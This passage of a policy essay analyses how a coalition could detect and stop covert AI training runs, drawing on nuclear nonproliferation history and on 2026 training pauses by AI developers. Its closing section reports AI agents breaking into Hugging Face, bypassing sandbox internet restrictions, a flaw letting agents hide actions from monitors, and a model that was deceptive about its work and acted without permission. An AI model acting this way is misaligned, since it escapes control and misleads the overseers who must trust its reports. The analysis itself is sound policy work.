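| Ending chip supplies | Months to years | Mostly | The target builds its own supply |
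| Sanctions | Months to years | Mostly | Retaliation, and pressure to make exceptions |
| Cyber disruption | Hours, after months of preparation | Partly | Damage spreads, or the target blames the wrong state |
| Physical destruction | Hours to days | No | Deaths and war |

The measures a coalition can most easily reverse are mostly too slow to stop a run already in progress. Sanctions take time to hurt, and a government a few weeks from finishing may decide to bear them. An embargo on new chips does not affect chips already installed. Closing cloud accounts is quick and reversible, but works only against a developer that rents its computing power from a company the coalition can reach.

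Cutting off supplies also requires help from countries and companies with their own interests. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the cloud companies would bargain over exemptions, security guarantees and access to technology. That bargaining could take longer than a training run, so a coalition would do better to finish it before a violation occurs.

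A cyberattack can disrupt a site quickly without killing anyone, but the attacker usually needs access to the network first. A coalition that discovers the site in the tenth month of a one-year project may not have time to get in. A careful cheater would also keep the site off the internet, making access harder.

The damage from sabotage can last much longer than a training run. Perrigo's TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government. Gladstone claims that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The researchers spent a year on the study and visited an American data centre with former special forces. They say they learned of an attempted attack on one component of another site that would have shut the whole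 site down for months.

The published version omits the details, so outsiders can't check the $20,000 figure. The claim that repairs would be slow is more credible, because some essential parts were on back order for several years. Many of those parts come mostly or only from China, and the authors expected China to delay deliveries if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. A Chinese site might therefore recover much sooner than an American one, so the coalition shouldn't assume that sabotage would delay both equally.

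Even a six-month delay could be very useful. If a cheater is two months from finishing a training run and sanctions take eight months to have much effect, sanctions alone will fail. A disruption that adds six months gives them just enough time to work. But the delay lasts only if the coalition has also found any other chips on which the cheater could resume training.

Physical destruction works most reliably against a large site whose location is known, but it is the hardest intervention to reverse if the evidence was wrong. States have bombed suspected nuclear facilities with mixed results.

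### What a coalition can do at each stage

Cutting off chips and demanding inspections work best before a run begins, when a delay of several months may keep the project from starting at all. The coalition can also use milder measures at this stage, which are easy to reverse if its suspicions are wrong. If a suspicious building turns out to be a cryptocurrency mine, inspectors can leave and a supplier can deliver the delayed electrical transformers.

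Once the chips are running, the coalition needs a measure that takes effect within weeks. It can order a declared site to switch off, and a refusal by the operator removes much of the doubt about what is going on. For a hidden site, the realistic choices are an ultimatum, disruption or destruction. An ultimatum is worth trying if the run has months left, but a short run may finish before the deadline.

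After the run, destroying the site can still take away most of the chips that would run the model, but it no longer removes the model itself, because copies of the weights may survive elsewhere. Suppose a developer has 500,000 H100e at its main site and 10,000 hidden elsewhere, and each copy of the model needs eight. Destroying the main site would cut the number of copies it could run at once from 63,750 to 1,250, a fall of 98%. That may give the coalition years if the danger comes from a huge artificial workforce, but not if a single copy is enough to cause the harm.

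Cloud companies become more important at this stage. A developer that trained its model on its own chips did not need them, but if it loses those chips, it may try to rent replacements under a false name. Each copy of the model needs only about one server, so the orders could be small and scattered. Scher and colleagues suggest that coalition members could ban outsiders from renting their chips if ordinary export limits proved too weak. Such a ban would probably stop a large fleet of copies but miss a few small ones.

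Checking how people use a finished model is also harder than checking whether they are training a new one. Scher and colleagues think checking use would need more invasive controls, because inspectors would have to tell dangerous from harmless work on the same chips. They also note that a model good enough to automate AI research could make up for some of the lost hardware by finding more efficient methods. In August 2025, they thought existing models did not obviously have this ability. That may no longer be true, given how quickly developers have been automating their research.

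The outcome the coalition fears usually comes some time after training ends. If the developer of the 24-month project needs another six months to put its model to large-scale use, the coalition has 24 months instead of 18 to detect the project early enough to act, and its chance of acting in time rises from 60% to 71%. But if it acts after training ends, it would confront a government that might already be using the model to strengthen its defences.

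If nothing else works, the members could abandon the limit and build a comparable system themselves. Scher and colleagues expect leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of doing so against the risk of letting a covert project win. A coalition that chose to race would no longer be trying to prevent the dangerous technology, only to prevent a monopoly on it.

### Delays built in beforehand

A coalition can give itself more time to respond to cheating by making legal hardware slower to convert to illegal training in advance. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting some chips with slow cables, so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. A cheater would have to rewire the data centre, which takes time and may alert inspectors. This advantage will shrink as developers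 learn to train with less communication between chips.

The draft would also let the Council limit annual chip production, so that no member could stockpile chips and then leave. A harsher version would destroy existing chips and close the factories. Scher and colleagues accept that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they are not sure the extra time is worth losing all the chips. They rely on monitoring and a firm response instead, so their plan leaves less time to act.

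Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would keep the chips but make them easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, beside China, and China would build its own in Canada, beside the United States. Each government could also have a switch to disable the other's chips. If the agreement collapsed, each owner would destroy its machines as it left, because otherwise the neighbouring power might seize them.

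This is meant to get rid of the chips without a war. One of the plan's authors argues that if each country kept its new data centres far from its rival and the deal broke down, the two might fight over them, or one might capture and hold the other's. Both might also leave the chips alone because the losses from attacking them would be too great, and then race with far more hardware than before the deal. Under the plan, each side would keep a smaller, agreed reserve of chips at home to fall back on if the deal failed.

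This would cut the time needed to respond to an open breach to hours. Each government would already know where the other's new chips were and have the means to destroy them, so it would only have to decide whether to act. It would help much less against a secret site, since a cheater would keep its hidden chips outside Canada.

Mutual exposure is better suited to discouraging an open race than to punishing secret cheating, because carrying out the threat could help a covert project. Suppose the world has 200 million H100e and a hidden site has 500,000, or 0.25% of the total. If both sides destroy their new data centres and fall back on reserves of 5 million each, the hidden site would have a tenth as much computing power as the rival's reserve. A government that has just discovered the site might therefore prefer to keep the agreement and deal with the site separately.

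Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient sites, though they are states with their own interests. Either could demand a lot in return, refuse, or change its mind after an election. He also doubts that vulnerability makes rivals calmer. In a crisis, each side might fear that the other was about to press the switch, and rush to move its chips or models first. The planned reserves would make such a loss less frightening, but only if each government believed the other had declared its whole reserve.

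### Evidence that officials explain away

All these schemes depend on officials believing the evidence, which a critic of Plan A argues is that plan's weakest point. Someone has to decide whether missing chips are a bookkeeping error or a sign of a secret project, and that person may badly want the harmless answer. A minister who negotiated the agreement, for example, would be reluctant to announce that it had failed. The plan's own list of possible failures includes regulators who defer to companies and leaders who approve risky systems because they are biased towards their own success.

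A defender could reply that Plan A depends on incentives, not on good character. A government that would lose its new data centres if it cheated has reason to comply, whoever is in charge. The critic accepts this for deliberate cheating but says that incentives can't prevent wishful readings of ambiguous evidence. That seems right, and the incentives may even encourage such readings, because a more severe agreed response gives officials more reason to conclude that no violation took place.

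A coalition can lose a lot of time if its officials are even slightly reluctant to act. In the 24-month example, the coalition has a 60% chance of detecting the project early enough to stop it. If officials dismiss one genuine warning in three and never return to it, the chance falls to 40%. If they insist on a second, independent sign in a later month, and the monthly chance of finding one stays at 5%, it falls to 23%. Agencies would normally search harder after a first sign, and if that raised the monthly chance to 50%, finding the second would take only about two months on average.

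The critic wants leaders to commit publicly to telling the truth, taking responsibility and repairing the harm they cause, but such promises are hard to enforce. A coalition could get more from rules that make doing nothing as difficult as acting. The technical body could issue a warning to all members after a fixed number of days, and a larger Council could adopt the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for inspections. Officials could still explain the evidence away, but they would have to do so in writing and before a deadline.

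## What attempts to stop secret nuclear programmes show

Governments have tried to stop one another from building nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and these attempts provide more evidence about threats, detection and timing than any other historical case. Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them. But in the best-known cases, such as North Korea and Iran, years of pressure either failed or left the outcome unsettled.

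### Programmes that never began

Both facts make sense if the threat of sanctions works mainly by keeping governments from starting a programme, as the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made the threat of American sanctions credible, and the United States began to impose them regularly. Governments that relied on the United States for trade or military protection mostly held back. Sanctions didn't stop the regimes that went ahead, which were inward-looking and had little to lose.

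This is a selection effect, because the threat determines which cases researchers later see. Suppose 20 governments want a bomb, and 16 of them depend heavily on the United States. The threat keeps all 16 from starting. The other four start, the United States imposes sanctions on them, and one gives up. Someone who studies only the imposed sanctions finds a success rate of 25%, but the policy has stopped 17 of the 20 governments.

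Miller tested the argument on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and the histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. He finds that the threat of sanctions contributed to a decline in the number of states pursuing nuclear weapons, but that sanctions failed to halt programmes already under way. According to Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, or about one every two years, and only a couple did so in the next three decades or so.

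Discussing Miller's later book in *ISSF Roundtable XI-9*, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) largely accept that sanctions worked but question how much of the decline they explain. Julia Macdonald points out that countries exporting nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the mid-1970s, which made the necessary equipment harder to buy. Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which also wanted to keep its allies from getting the bomb. American threats probably did prevent some programmes, but export controls and Soviet opposition also contributed.

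A threat can occasionally stop a programme that has already begun. In *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller concludes from the cases of Taiwan and Pakistan that this can happen when a government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. A clear warning can correct that mistake, but it gives a government that already expected sanctions no new reason to stop.

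A coalition may therefore be able to deter covert training runs in countries that depend on its members for chips, cloud computing and protection. It is much less likely to deter China, which depends on the United States far less than South Korea did. Miller's evidence can't show whether anyone could deter the United States, because it was the country making the threats. If a coalition has to impose sanctions over a covert run, the government responsible has probably already decided to put up with them.

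For a threat to work, the target must also still have something to lose. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so threatening to cut off that access would deter China less than it would have before 2022. Miller (2019) recommends making relief from sanctions prompt and meaningful, and sometimes lifting sanctions imposed over other disputes, so that a government gains something by giving up its programme. A coalition could similarly offer more chips to members that comply, but it would then have more chips to track.

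### How long secret programmes stayed secret

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, count four clear cases of secret nuclear efforts that other countries have uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. The table adds Libya and Iran's second enrichment site, Fordow. The start dates and the details for Libya and Fordow are the commonly cited ones and are less certain than the rest.

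| Case | Approximate start | Discovery | Main response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, uranium enrichment | After June 1981 | 1991, after the Gulf War | Inspections and dismantling | Programme ended |
| North Korea | 1980s | Early 1990s; renewed work from 2002 | A freeze from 1994 to 2002, then talks and sanctions | First nuclear test in 2006 |
| Iran, Natanz | About 2000 | 2002 | Talks, sanctions, sabotage and, in 2025, airstrikes | No known bomb by mid-2025 |
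| Iran, Fordow | About 2006 | 2009 | As for Natanz | As for Natanz |
| Syria, al-Kibar reactor | About 2001 | By 2007 | Israeli airstrike in 2007 | Reactor destroyed |
| Libya | Late 1990s | By 2003 | Negotiations and the seizure of a shipment | Programme abandoned in 2003 |

Iraq hid its enrichment work for about a decade despite accepting international inspections. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on sites and materials that Iraq had declared, and the secret work was elsewhere. The IAEA later gained wider powers in countries that agreed to them. A coalition that sent inspectors only to declared data centres would repeat the same mistake.

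Nuclear programmes are slow, so some could still be stopped even if discovered late. Iraq had worked on a bomb for ten years and still had none when inspectors found its programme. The hidden AI project described earlier would be over in 20 months, so even the two years or so that outsiders took to expose Natanz would be too long.

These lags are only a rough guide. The list leaves out any programme nobody has found, which makes detection look better than it was. It may also leave out small efforts that intelligence agencies noticed early and governments ended quietly. Much of the information about Iraq came from inspections after a military defeat, which no coalition could count on.

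In North Korea, the main problem was the response. Inspectors had reason to doubt the country's declarations by the early 1990s, more than a decade before its first nuclear test. The United States negotiated, prepared for war, and obtained a freeze that lasted eight years. Early detection gave it plenty of time, but it never found a measure it was willing to use that would have ended the programme permanently.

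### What bombing achieved

A summary of Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* mentions more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes and a longer history of serious plans to attack them. Many of the targets were officially peaceful programmes under IAEA inspection. Inspections evidently did not always reassure rivals, which should worry any government that a coalition asks to declare its data centres.

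The most debated case is Israel's attack in June 1981 on Osirak, a French-supplied reactor in Iraq. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, concludes that the attack led Iraq to begin a covert weapons programme but also pushed it onto a harder and slower technical route. Despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later. The conventional view had simply credited the attack with keeping Saddam Hussein from getting a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War.

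USC Dornsife describes Iraq's weapons effort before Israel's attack as more an ambition than a working programme. France had promised to shut the reactor down if it detected any attempt to use it for weapons. Critics of the attack add that the reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium, and that Iraq would probably have lost its fuel supply if it had tried to produce any. If they are right, Israel destroyed a visible project that a supplier could have stopped, and Iraq replaced it with one that inspectors missed for a decade.

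A coalition that bombed a data centre could get the same result. A government that had been casually breaking a limit might decide that it urgently needed advanced AI and put its next data centre underground. The coalition would be worse off than Israel in one respect, because Iraq had to change its technical approach, while an AI developer could resume the same work on other chips.

The Syrian strike looks more successful. Syria had a single reactor, which it could not easily replace, and there is no sign that it rebuilt its programme. A strike is likely to be most effective when a programme depends so heavily on one facility. The same would be true of an AI project that had put nearly all its chips in one building and could not buy more.

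When Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, Iran had several sites and long experience of building centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In the following weeks, leaked and official American estimates of how far the attacks had set the programme back reportedly ranged from a few months to about two years, even though the attackers had known the main sites for many years. A coalition that had only just found a hidden data centre would probably be even less sure of what an attack had achieved.

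### Why states wait to attack

A state that knows about a rival's nuclear programme still has to decide when to act. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model this as a contest between a proliferator, which makes progress by trial and error, and an opponent that observes this progress imperfectly. In a simple version, the proliferator has to complete two stages, and in each period it has some chance of completing its current one. The opponent sometimes learns which stage the programme has reached, and otherwise learns nothing.

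If the opponent attacks early, it may fight a war it never needed, because the programme could stall for years. If it waits too long, it faces a nuclear-armed rival and has to concede more in every later dispute. The opponent therefore waits until it sees the programme reach its last stage, or until it has gone so long without news that it fears the programme has reached that stage.

Even then, it attacks only if a nuclear-armed rival would weaken it enough. Let p be its present chance of winning a war, c its own cost of fighting, and C the cost to both sides together, with costs measured as shares of whatever the two states are disputing. Let D be the amount by which the rival's bomb would reduce p. The weight w is larger when the programme is likely to succeed soon and when the opponent cares more about the future. The opponent attacks a programme in its last stage if

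w × (D − C) > 1 − p + c

The left-hand side is the future loss that war would prevent, after allowing for the costs of fighting. The right-hand side is what the opponent immediately gives up by fighting. Suppose the programme has a 30% chance of succeeding in each period and the opponent values each period 5% less than the one before, so w is 5.7. If p is 90%, c is 3% and C is 6%, the right-hand side is 0.13. If a bomb would cut the opponent's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, the left-hand side is 1.94 and the opponent attacks. If it would cut that chance by only 8 points, the left-hand side is about 0.11 and the opponent tolerates the programme.

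A government that thinks a rival's AI could overturn the balance of power therefore has a strong reason to attack. But a rival that shares this belief will also value the project more, so the disputes in which a threat to attack is most credible may also be those in which the rival is hardest to deter.

### What silence tells the other side

When an opponent hears nothing about a nuclear programme, its suspicions depend on which stage of the programme is slower. Suppose a programme has a 30% chance each year of completing the first stage and, after that, a 10% chance each year of completing the second. After one year without news, the opponent should think there is a 28% chance that the programme has reached the second stage. That chance rises to 60% after three years and 77% after five, so the opponent may eventually attack on suspicion alone.

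If the second stage is quick, with a 50% chance of completion each year, the estimate never rises above 43%, because a programme that had reached the last stage would probably have finished by now and the opponent would have seen a nuclear test.

In a hidden AI project, construction takes 16 months on average, and experiments and training take another four. Suppose a coalition knows that a project began a year ago but has learned nothing since. If completion were as visible as a nuclear test, the coalition would know that the project was unfinished. It could then infer a 19% chance that experiments and training were under way and an 81% chance that construction was continuing.

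But a developer can finish a model without anyone outside noticing. If the coalition allows for that, the chances are 46% that the project is still under construction, 11% that it is running experiments or training, and 43% that it has finished. A coalition would do better to respond to undeclared construction than to wait for proof of training, as a state might wait for a nuclear programme to near completion. If it waited, it would usually have only a few months to get the proof and act on it.

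### Do real states behave like this?

Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarises Bas and Coe's test of their model, which used 219 cases from earlier research. The chance of a preventive attack was about 6% when observers thought a programme was less than four years from success, and 1.9% when they thought it was further away. Governments were also more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near.

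So attacks become more likely as a programme approaches success, but they remain rare. If each case covers one year, a programme that spent four years near completion faced about a 22% chance of attack. In the simplest deterrence example earlier, the cheater held back only if it thought the coalition had at least a 40% chance of stopping it. Past behaviour alone would not convince a cheater that force was that likely to stop it, although sanctions and sabotage would raise the overall chance of being stopped.

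Bas and Coe also conclude from the model that better monitoring and efforts to delay a programme may sometimes encourage proliferation. An opponent whose intelligence improves slightly may feel able to wait for the next report, and the programme may succeed in the meantime. A large improvement is more likely to help, because the opponent will usually catch the programme in its last stage. Measures that slow a programme can make the opponent less worried and lead it to put off an attack.

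Better monitoring still helps by reducing the chance of a war based on a wrong guess, and a coalition can avoid the trap by deciding beforehand how long it will wait for clearer evidence. But export controls could create false confidence if officials assumed that a chip shortage gave them years to act when a better algorithm had cut that time to months.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows the danger of acting on suspicion. Contributors to the political science blog Duck of Minerva argue that Washington's main motive was to prevent suspected Iraqi nuclear weapons, though scholars still disagree about this. In Bas and Coe's model, a state can misjudge how close a rival is to building a bomb, but the rival really is trying to build one. The error over Iraq was worse because Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme by then. A coalition looking for covert training runs could make the same error,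 especially if an innocent government kept inspectors out to protect other secrets.

States can negotiate instead of fighting. In later work, Bas and Coe find that agreements to stop a nuclear programme are most likely when it is rudimentary or nearly complete. An early agreement depends on sanctions for enforcement, while the threat of immediate conflict can enforce a late one. But a late agreement has to offer the proliferator more, and if the proliferator expects such an offer, it will refuse an early agreement and continue the programme.

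A coalition known to offer generous terms to anyone close to completing a forbidden AI model would create the same incentive. It could promise better terms to those who confess early, but it would have to keep that promise even when a cheater was weeks from finishing and a more generous offer seemed safest. A short training run may leave no time to negotiate a late agreement.

### When hiding gets easier

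The nuclear cases come from decades when building a bomb usually required large industrial sites. Allison and Herzog ask what happens if new technology makes a programme easier to hide. Their examples are AI models that replace scarce experts and 3D printers that make specialised parts. Other technologies help detection, such as heat-sensing satellites and software that looks for suspicious patterns in trade.

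In Allison and Herzog's model, concealment has a score of 20 in 2025 and detection has a score of 50. Concealment improves continuously, quickly at first and then more slowly, up to a limit of 120. Detection improves in steps, because governments tend to pay for it after a crisis. The chance that anyone discovers a programme falls as concealment's lead over detection grows, but never below 10%. Allison and Herzog assume one attempt every 20 years on average, based on ten capable countries that each have a 0.5% chance of trying in any year.

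The table shows the chance that at least one nuclear programme goes undetected over ten years. In the normal case, detection gains five points in year 3 and four in year 7. Early investment adds 12 points in year 1 and 10 points each in years 3 and 6, and makes the monitors better at using their lead. The comparison also covers what happens if more governments attempt secret programmes once concealment is far ahead of detection, which can raise the number of attempts up to fourfold.

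| Concealment technology doubles every | Normal detection | Early investment | Normal detection, more attempts | Early investment, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Early investment almost eliminates the risk when concealment improves slowly. It achieves little when concealment improves fastest, because concealment approaches its limit of 120 after a few years, while detection never exceeds 82. When concealment is improving quickly, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than making it twice as large.

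Allison and Herzog chose these inputs for illustration, so the percentages are not forecasts. They also seem to be wrong to say that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest cases. Their formula implies a fall of only about 6%, because the share of programmes that escape detection would drop from at most 90% to at most 85%.

The finding about timing is more robust, and it probably applies to AI training too. Companies have commercial reasons to develop algorithms that need fewer chips and methods that spread training over many sites, and both make a training run easier to hide. But few customers want to buy equipment for verifying a treaty. Governments made some of their biggest improvements to nuclear monitoring only after discovering Iraq's weapons programme and the black market run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. If governments waited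 for the first covert training run before paying for better detection, the improvements would come too late for that run and perhaps for several more.

### How far the comparison goes

A coalition that counts chips would be using much the same strategy as nuclear inspectors. A country can assemble a bomb in a small laboratory, so inspectors concentrate on the enriched uranium or plutonium it needs. Producing these materials usually requires large plants or releases traces that instruments can detect. AI training is also hard to see from outside, so a coalition would track chips, which are the equivalent physical bottleneck.

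AI chips are weaker evidence of a secret programme than highly enriched uranium is. The uranium has few civilian uses, so an undeclared stock is alarming wherever it turns up, whereas AI chips fill ordinary commercial data centres. The same chips can also train one model after another, while a bomb uses up its material. Inspectors who find the chips years later may be unable to tell how many forbidden models were trained on them.

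An even bigger difference is that AI models can be copied. A state that steals a bomb design still has to make or buy the material for every weapon, so destroying its enrichment plant limits how many it can build. But a state that steals a model's weights has the finished model, and copies of it can survive the destruction of any one data centre.

Nuclear inspectors also have a more established system than an AI coalition would. The IAEA has had decades to develop its methods, and it aims for about a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of a significant amount of nuclear material. That target applies only to declared material in countries that have accepted inspections. An AI coalition would start without tested equipment and would often need results within 90 days.

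The most useful similarity is that both technologies depend on a few suppliers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group made it harder to buy what a weapons programme needs, and a coalition that included the main chip-making countries could do the same for AI. Private sellers can get round such controls, as Khan's network and the chip smugglers did. But Khan sold technology for making enriched uranium, so his customers could hope to become self-sufficient, whereas buying smuggled chips doesn't enable a country to make its own. A coalition might therefore have more lasting leverage over AI than exporters had over nuclear weapons, at least over countries that can't make advanced chips themselves.

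That leverage would be weakest against China, which has its own chip industry, and the United States, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips. Nuclear history gives little reason to expect that a coalition could stop countries of that size. American sanctions worked best on weaker states that needed American help. The superpowers also kept their own bombs while trying to stop other countries from getting them, which is partly why MIRI prefers to compare its proposed agreement with a wartime alliance. The closest precedents are the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, sooner than most American analysts expected, and China tested one in 1964, after American officials had considered attacking its nuclear sites and decided not to.

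## When a developer's plans stop yielding to pressure

A threat that would have kept a developer from starting a project may fail to stop it a year later, even if the coalition is just as strong and determined. By then the developer has bought chips, signed contracts and made promises. Its plans harden as these commitments grow, until outside pressure no longer changes what it does. The coalition can therefore lose its influence well before the model is finished.

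### A penalty that comes too late

Suppose a project costs 100, the finished model is worth 160 to the developer, and complying is worth nothing. The coalition is certain to impose a penalty of 80 on anyone who builds such a model. A developer that knows this doesn't start, because it would end up with −20 (160 − 100 − 80).

Now suppose the developer started before the coalition announced the penalty, and has already spent 80 of the 100, which it can't get back. Finishing costs another 20 and brings in 160, so the developer is 140 better off finishing than stopping. A penalty above 60 would have prevented the start, but stopping the project now takes one above 140.

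This developer is behaving rationally. It cannot recover the 80, which is a sunk cost, so it compares only the remaining cost with what it stands to gain. But people also carry on when the remaining cost is greater than the gain. The organisational psychologist Barry Staw called this escalation of commitment. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), he had 240 business students play executives who divided a company's research money between two divisions. Students who had picked a division themselves, and then learned that it had done badly, gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million. Students who got the same bad news about somebody else's choice gave it about $9 million. Staw thought the first group was trying to justify its earlier decision.

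A calculating developer and an escalating one can behave differently when it is uncertain whether the model will work. Suppose the model would be worth 320 if it worked and had a 50% chance of working at the start, for an average value of 160. If tests at the 80% mark raise that chance to 90%, finishing is worth 288 and costs 20, so the coalition needs a penalty above 268. If the tests lower the chance to 5%, finishing is worth only 16 and still costs 20. A calculating developer would then quit without any penalty, so one that carries on is escalating.

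A coalition can influence a calculating developer with a heavier penalty or a better offer. If the developer's leaders are instead defending their own past judgement, a public threat may only make them more stubborn, and having someone else make the decision would help more. Outsiders will seldom know the developer's test results, so they can't easily tell which kind they face.

### How commitments build up

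An AI developer that owns its chips has little left to pay by the time training begins. At MIRI's rough price, 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion. Running them for 90 days takes about $23 million of electricity, assuming 1.5 kilowatts per chip and $70 per megawatt-hour. Leaving out the building and staff, the developer has therefore paid more than 99% of the bill before the run starts. It does give up other income from the chips, which would be about $430 million if it rented them out for those 90 days at $2 an hour each.

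Contracts can commit a developer before it has paid anything. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer must pay for the electricity or chips whether or not it uses them, so cancelling the project does not save that money.

Investors add to the pressure. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). People who buy shares at that price expect a steady supply of better models. Before its stock market debut, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026)). The warning may also make it easier for the company to pause, because shareholders who have read it would find it harder to sue over a pause.

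Managers who championed a project have reputations to protect, and researchers may leave for a rival if their work stops.

Fear of rivals can lead a developer to drop a promise before it has to keep it. Anthropic used to promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards, but it dropped the promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy has a public list of safety goals, but Anthropic describes them as "no hard commitments", according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

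### Collingridge's dilemma

If a developer's plans become harder to change over time, a coalition should act early, but that is when it has the least reason to think a project is dangerous. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change before people know what harm it will do, but by the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

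Suppose cancelling a planned data centre costs 10, and there is a 5% chance that a model trained there will do 100 of damage. The expected damage is 5, so cancelling isn't worth it. Later, tests on the trained model raise the chance to 60%, but by then so many companies rely on the model that withdrawing it costs 80. The expected damage is now 60, still less than the cost of withdrawal, so officials who weigh the costs correctly both times never act.

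Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are cheap to reverse. Suppose that spending 2 at the outset, perhaps on keeping an older model ready as a replacement, cuts the later cost of withdrawal from 80 to 30. Withdrawing the model after bad test results then saves 30 overall. If good results mean the model is safe, bad ones occur one time in twelve, so the precaution is worth 2.5 on average, more than the 2 it costs.

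A compute threshold avoids the dilemma by forbidding large runs before anyone has shown that a particular run is harmful, but it also stops some harmless ones.

### What can still change at each stage

| Stage | What can still change | Who can change it | Main cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and chip orders | Almost everything, including the size and purpose of the site | The developer, lenders, planners, power companies, chip suppliers and their governments | Deposits and cancellation fees |
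| Chips installed | What the chips compute | The developer, or a government that can cut the power | Little, if other work is ready for them |
| Experiments and main run | Methods, size and timing; the run can stop at a checkpoint | The developer and any inspectors on site | Idle chips and a later finish |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, rewards and safeguards, or the whole stage | As above | Weeks or months of work on top of the base model |
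| Internal use | Which staff and systems may use the model | The developer, or its own government | Slower research |
| Release | Access through the developer's servers, but not published weights | The developer, regulators and courts | Lost customers and revenue |

Far fewer people can stop a project once the chips are in place. Before that, a bank or a power company can delay a data centre for ordinary business reasons, but afterwards the developer can carry on without new help from most of those who could have stopped it.

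The main training run is easier to interrupt than its size suggests. Anthropic postponed the main run for a new base model by more than a month to better protect its weights from theft, and disclosed the delay in its stock market filing. If outsiders need a filing to learn that a leading company has postponed a major run, they would presumably also struggle to notice when one starts.

Using a model internally may make a developer's plans harder to change than they appear, because the company can come to depend on a model it has never released. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expects that AI models will soon do most of its security work, including defending it against other models. Withdrawing a suspect model might then weaken the company's defences against the next one.

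A developer can partly reverse a release if customers use the model through the developer's servers. OpenAI first gave the most advanced cyber abilities of its Astra model to a small group of testers, so it could have withdrawn access without much disruption. Nobody can recall published weights, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for more safety tests when it delayed an open-weight model in 2025, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*.

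### The pauses of 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment, and put its largest planned run on hold. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that smaller training runs, other research and product work were continuing. The company restarted the large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing Astra six days later.

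OpenAI said the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. It estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation probably cost $4 million to $15 million, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The research delay probably cost far more.

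In September an agent in training bypassed the internet restrictions, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI cut the training systems off from the internet and had teams of its own agents look for ways out. The agents found several, including previously unknown flaws in open-source software. In an earlier review, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*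 (2026).

While that pause was under way, OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI kept the base model and hoped to do more reinforcement learning on it. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the news about GPT-6.1.

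Plans may harden as a project advances, but a developer can evidently still change them late if it has a good fallback. OpenAI abandoned a product close to release, although it had already paid most of the cost. It gave up much less than a whole model, since it could reuse the base model and customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

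Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. For several weeks, it also paused training in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause, so a company may show restraint without a formal commitment. But the rewritten policy still makes it easier for the company to refuse to pause next time.

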